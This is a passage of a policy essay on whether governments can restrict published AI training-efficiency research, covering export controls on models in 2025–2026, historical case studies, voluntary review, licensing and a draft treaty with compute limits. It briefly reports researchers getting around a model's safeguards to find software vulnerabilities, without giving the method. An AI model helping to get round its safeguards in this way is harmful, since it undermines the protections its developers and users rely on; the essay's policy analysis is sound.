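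The bureau could try to narrow these exclusions. It already controls some published encryption software, as well as files posted online that a machine tool can use to make gun parts. A similar exception for AI training code would face the constitutional problems raised in Bernstein over encryption code.

### Controls on models in 2025 and 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, as well as chips. It did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule and removed the entry for weights from the control list in November 2026.

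In between, the administration restricted two models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use it to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

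The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was its power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it new for the department to treat a model as a controlled item and remote use of a model as an export. Officials had said in three earlier advisory opinions that using software remotely was not an export.

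Others questioned the order too. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department followed the public notice process that the law requires for emerging technologies. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On June 26 the department let a set of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again. In return, Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, an outcome Bove (2026) calls "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases,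 according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company had also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

Controls like these don't cover published methods. A license requirement for a model limits who may use or copy one set of parameters, whereas a method describes how to produce such a set. Anthropic could have obeyed the June order and still published a paper on how it trained Fable 5. A reader with enough chips could then have trained a similar model that the order did not name. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, though export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For a published method, the main chokepoint left is the supply of chips.

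Restricting a model can slow research indirectly, since researchers increasingly use AI systems to find better methods. But it has no effect on methods that are already public.

### Three advances as a test

Three past advances show how hard it would have been to review efficiency research at the time.

Google researchers introduced the Transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, they trained all their models on one machine with eight chips. A reviewer would have seen that the Transformer beat the best translation systems with a fraction of the computation for training, but could not have seen how much this advantage would grow with scale, because nobody had yet trained a large Transformer on general text. Other groups were already building networks around attention, the Transformer's central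 mechanism, which dated from 2014, and one of them would probably have found a similar design within a few years. Keeping the Transformer secret would have delayed better translation and search, and probably also AlphaFold 2, which uses attention to predict protein structures.

The sparse mixture of experts would have been much easier to recognize, because its purpose is to get more from each operation. In January 2017 another Google team reported that it could make a network over 1,000 times larger with only a small loss of computational efficiency. But researchers had published the basic idea in 1991, so a reviewer could have kept secret only the details that made it work at scale. Doing so would have made large models more expensive to run for everyone, including hospitals and universities.

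Reinforcement learning for reasoning looked like a minor improvement until someone applied it to a strong model. In a February 2024 paper, DeepSeek published the algorithm it later used for R1. There it raised a small model's score on a math test from 46.8 to 51.7 percent, a gain unlikely to have alarmed a reviewer. Seven months later, OpenAI's o1 showed what such training could do for a strong model. OpenAI kept its method secret, but in January 2025 DeepSeek and Moonshot both published theirs. Their papers let universities build and study reasoning models, which outsiders could not do with o1.

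### Keeping research open and adapting the hardware rules

The mildest proposal is to leave research unrestricted and adjust the hardware rules as methods improve. Governments could revise legal thresholds and make it easier to tighten limits on chips later. Barnett recommends that they locate existing stocks of AI chips, require new chips to report their location, and keep chipmaking equipment in few countries. He also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent computation instead.

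Renting out compute instead of selling chips would make it much easier to respond to efficiency gains. If a newly published method halves the compute needed for a dangerous capability, a cloud provider can halve a customer's allowance the same week. If the customer has bought the chips, the government has to find them and take them back.

This approach would not have restricted publication in any of the three cases. It would have preserved a relative lead reasonably well, especially since the Transformer and the mixture of experts help developers with large clusters most. An absolute limit would have been much harder to maintain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. To offset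 a gain of that size, a government that allowed sixteen unmonitored chips would have had to lower the limit to two.

Officials would also have to know when to act. Barnett warns that no clear signal shows when too many chips have spread or when a model has become too dangerous to contain. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, while it is relatively cheap. That is sensible even for a government that never intends to restrict research, because every other proposal also works better if officials know where the chips are.

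### Voluntary review and staged release

Researchers can also delay or limit publication. OpenAI tried this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and false news, so it released only a much smaller version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, after OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students at Brown University had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train their own copy and had released it.

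The delay gave outside researchers time to study how well people could detect the model's writing. But OpenAI staged only the release of the weights. It published a paper describing the model on the first day, which let the students copy it. Protecting a compute limit would require prioritizing withholding the method over withholding the weights, because the method lets an actor with few chips train later models.

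The debate over GPT-2 led Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, to ask when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders more if many people will look for a solution and an effective one exists and can spread quickly. Software flaws often meet these conditions because a company can send a repair to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers should not simply adopt the disclosure habits of computer security, since many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are harder to fix. Efficiency gains are even harder to counter because no repair can undo them, although defenders can use the methods too.

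US export rules would allow a voluntary government review of papers. Research submitted for such a review still counts as intended for publication, as long as its authors release it in line with the review. Scientists have also agreed to limits without a law, as when biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference adopted guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

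An executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary review of AI models that lasts up to 30 days before release. The review focuses on cyber capabilities and doesn't cover papers on training methods. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary it is, since the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order even though the company had let officials preview the model.

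Voluntary review would have changed little in the three cases. The Transformer's inventors had no reason to think a translation system was dangerous. Google might have delayed publishing the details of its mixture-of-experts design, but other groups could have worked from the idea published in 1991. OpenAI did withhold its reasoning method, but a comparable one was public about four months later. A delay of that length would keep a compute limit effective for only slightly longer.

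### Confidential notice to a government

Governments could instead require developers to notify a government body of a large efficiency gain before publishing it, without requiring them to get permission. Officials could then lower a compute threshold, reduce cloud allowances or warn defenders before the method spreads.

Barnett recommends that developers report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip stocks, and suggests staff interviews and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. A duty to report efficiency gains would be a natural addition. Anthropic promised in June to give the government early access to important new models and to share information about attempts to get around its safeguards, but its list of commitments doesn't mention training methods.

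The duty would need a clear trigger, such as a method that cuts training compute at least threefold in the developer's own tests. At g = 3, such a method is worth at least a year of progress. Few methods would qualify, since most of the gains in the MIT ablations were below twofold. But ten improvements of 1.3-fold each would multiply to almost 14-fold if they didn't overlap, and none would trigger a report. The government would therefore also have to regularly measure how much compute the best available methods need.

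Reasoning models are the best argument for giving officials advance notice. Before releasing o1, OpenAI could have told them that a small amount of additional training had greatly improved its model, without revealing how the training worked. Lawmakers would then have learned earlier that their thresholds did not account for an important source of capability.

Notice would have been less useful for the Transformer. Google could have reported that the method reduced the compute needed for translation, but it had not yet recognized the general advance. The most valuable reports would have come later, when companies with large clusters measured how the method's advantage grew with scale. A government also lacks these measurements most, because outsiders can read about a method but often can't afford to test it on large clusters.

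This proposal would sacrifice very little research. Its main risk is that a government office would collect information that rival states and companies badly want. The office could reduce this risk by collecting only the size of each efficiency gain, not the method.

### Licensing and classification

Under a licensing system, researchers would need permission to publish certain methods. The US government could try to create one by narrowing the export control exclusion for published work. Mayer Brown mentions a temporary category on the export control list that the bureau could use for AI models of concern once it settles on technical criteria. The same category might cover unpublished training methods.

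Classification would go further by making it illegal to share a method with anyone without clearance. The Atomic Energy Act already restricts some discoveries about nuclear weapons this way, even when private researchers make them, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for AI. A classified method would also need protection from spies, which could require the costly measures in the upper levels of RAND's scheme.

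The government has more freedom to restrict research it pays for. Export rules already recognize that a federal sponsor may review results before publication and block their release. Universities would know the terms before accepting the money. But much of the most important efficiency research comes from companies that don't depend on federal grants.

The June order gives some idea of how a sudden control on methods would affect a laboratory. According to Just Security, foreign nationals make up a substantial part of the American AI workforce in key technical fields. If a method required a license, a company might have to stop some of its own engineers from reading their colleagues' code. Anthropic could turn off a model when it had no way to check nationality, but it could not take back knowledge of a method from foreign engineers who had helped invent it.

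To impose a control under the 2018 act, officials must also weigh whether other countries are developing the technology, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), a student article in a law journal, concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective by these criteria. The case for controlling a general training method would probably be even weaker than for most software, because Chinese companies are working on the same problems, American developers depend on one another's results, and a short description may be enough for a foreign engineer to reproduce the method.

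A licensing office would probably have approved the Transformer paper in 2017 and, if it had authority over DeepSeek, that company's algorithm in February 2024. It might have stopped Google's paper on the mixture of experts, but that would have held back a technique whose basis was public. To stop all three, the office would have had to refuse a great many papers that turned out not to matter. Licensing looks more workable for methods that are already shown to be powerful at large scale and that only a few companies know.

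### A treaty that restricts research

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for restricting AI research. They work at MIRI and believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with anything like today's methods. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents anyone from building it, possibly for decades. Their draft treaty is the source of the sixteen-chip limit in the worked case. Larger clusters would have to operate in monitored facilities, and every training run would fall under one of three rules:

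| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low by current standards, at about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. The group chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and because models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP will keep improving until the treaty takes effect.

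The treaty would also restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training a model across scattered clusters, or for evading the compute limits
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would classify this research as controlled or prohibited. Countries would monitor controlled research and could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

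#### Why limit research as well as compute?

Scher and colleagues give three reasons why compute limits alone would fail. Ordinary progress would force inspectors to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. A single discovery like the Transformer could make this necessary with little warning. A type of AI other than deep learning might also need far less compute from the start.

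The erosion formula shows how much research the treaty would have to prevent. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the treaty limits training to 10²⁴. Permitted training would reach the capability after 4.2 years at g = 3, or 1.7 years at g = 16. For the limit to last twenty years, the compute requirement could fall no more than about 1.26-fold a year. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the treaty would therefore have to prevent about four fifths of the progress expected at g = 3 and more than nine tenths at g = 16.

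In *The Closing Window*, Barnett analyzes a regime based on this treaty and agrees that it would need limits on research. He is also one of the treaty's four drafters, so his agreement is not independent support. He also describes in detail how governments could lose the ability to impose such a regime. Besides better algorithms, he lists hidden chips, training spread over many small clusters, the release of a dangerous model, and political opposition once people and companies depend on AI.

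#### Checking compliance

Chip monitoring would reveal little of the forbidden research, so inspectors would have to watch people. The Transformer's inventors used eight chips much slower than H100s and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the monitoring threshold.

Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in neighboring fields, punish violations, and take confidential reports from anyone who accidentally made a forbidden discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Countries could offer whistleblowers asylum and money. Inspectors would check that training runs in the middle band used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest banned research.

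Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can advance the state of the art in AI. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. They also point to a center founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so they would be less tempted to help other countries build nuclear weapons.

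Surveillance of top researchers is practical at these numbers, but it might not catch enough discoveries. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programs. The three cases also reveal a gap in the treaty's definition. The Transformer was a translation system, so the exemption for particular applications might have protected it. The mixture of experts would clearly count as a way to save compute, and reinforcement learning for reasoning as a way to improve general-purpose models, but either could begin as a small experiment that looked harmless to its inventors.

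AI systems that do research are a more serious problem. When Scher and colleagues wrote, they thought countries could keep running existing models freely because it was not obvious that those models could speed up AI research much. Models have since improved greatly and do a growing share of the leading companies' research. Barnett accepts that restricting human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could replace them. Governments would then have to monitor how people use finished models as well as how they train new ones. Monitoring use is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 chips to train may run on a few.

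The treaty would sacrifice much more than the other proposals. If it had existed in 2017, it might have prevented most of the AI progress since, including the useful part. Scher and colleagues accept this loss because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify it. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller, or that safety research needs better models to study, could reasonably reject the treaty even if its inspections worked perfectly. But limits on research are hard to avoid for someone who shares Scher and colleagues' estimate of the danger, because a fixed compute limit would stop working within a few years.

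### Free speech and vague rules

An American who needs a license to publish a paper can argue that the government is violating the First Amendment, and a treaty would not remove the problem because it can't override the Constitution. The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* before an appeals court ruled, so the limits of its power over privately discovered secrets remain uncertain. Supporters of restrictions can reply that several measures avoid or reduce this problem. Requiring researchers to report an efficiency gain, without making them wait for permission to publish, interferes less with speech. Conditions on grants apply only to people who accept the money, and a limit on large experiments regulates conduct rather than speech. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could begin with controls on funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law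 and keep their jobs.

A related complaint is that efficiency research has no clear boundary. Engineers save compute with better optimizers, cleaner data, faster memory access and many other improvements, some of which also help weather forecasting or video games. Under the draft treaty, the international office would answer researchers' questions and revise the categories as the field changes. That would help people who know they are near the boundary, but not someone who discovers a general method while working on something else. Cautious universities might also abandon harmless projects.

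### Foreign research and powerful incumbents

A rule in one country can't stop researchers elsewhere from publishing. An American publication ban would not have kept DeepSeek and Moonshot from releasing their reasoning methods, though it might delay a method that takes a very large cluster to test. A treaty could cover these companies if China joined, which is why Scher and colleagues put the United States and China at its center as equals.

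Small companies and universities have a different objection, which is that if the government restricts publication, the methods stay with the companies that discovered them, which already have the most chips. Officials may also choose who else can benefit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided which organizations could use Mythos 5 before its general controls ended. HSF Kramer notes that the administration reportedly asked OpenAI the same month to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations first.

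A licensing body could share restricted training methods with vetted universities and start-ups. Congress set a precedent in 1954 when it changed the Atomic Energy Act so that private companies could receive some Restricted Data and develop nuclear power. But each new recipient of these methods would make a leak more likely, so officials would have to weigh competition against secrecy.

Scher and colleagues also respond to the objection that tracking researchers and centralizing chips would help authoritarian governments. They argue that unrestricted development carries a greater risk of authoritarianism because it could give a handful of people control of an extremely powerful AI. This argument is stronger against uncontrolled competition than against milder rules, such as confidential notice, that don't require tracking researchers.

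### Could reviewers keep up?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

If a similar model wrote 722 papers on efficient training, an expert who needed two days for each would take more than six years to read them all. The NSA's voluntary scheme reportedly received only around 200 cryptography papers in the 1980s.

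Computers could do some of the reviewing, but less easily than in mathematics. About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proofs, according to the Xena Project. To check an efficiency gain, someone has to train models with and without the new method. If each test took 10²¹ FLOP, a government with 10,000 H100s could test all 722 methods in about two days. Tests of 10²⁴ FLOP each, which might be necessary to find scale-dependent advances, would take the same H100s almost six years. Reviewers would have to choose a few promising methods for large tests, and they could easily have passed over the Transformer.

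All 722 manuscripts in the October release came from OpenAI, so a single agreement with the company could have given officials access to them before publication. While only a few companies have models that can produce research on this scale, reviewing discoveries at those companies is more practical than waiting for thousands of separate authors to submit papers. Such agreements will cover less of the research once open-weight models can do the same work, which may take only several months if they continue to trail the leading models by as little as they do now.
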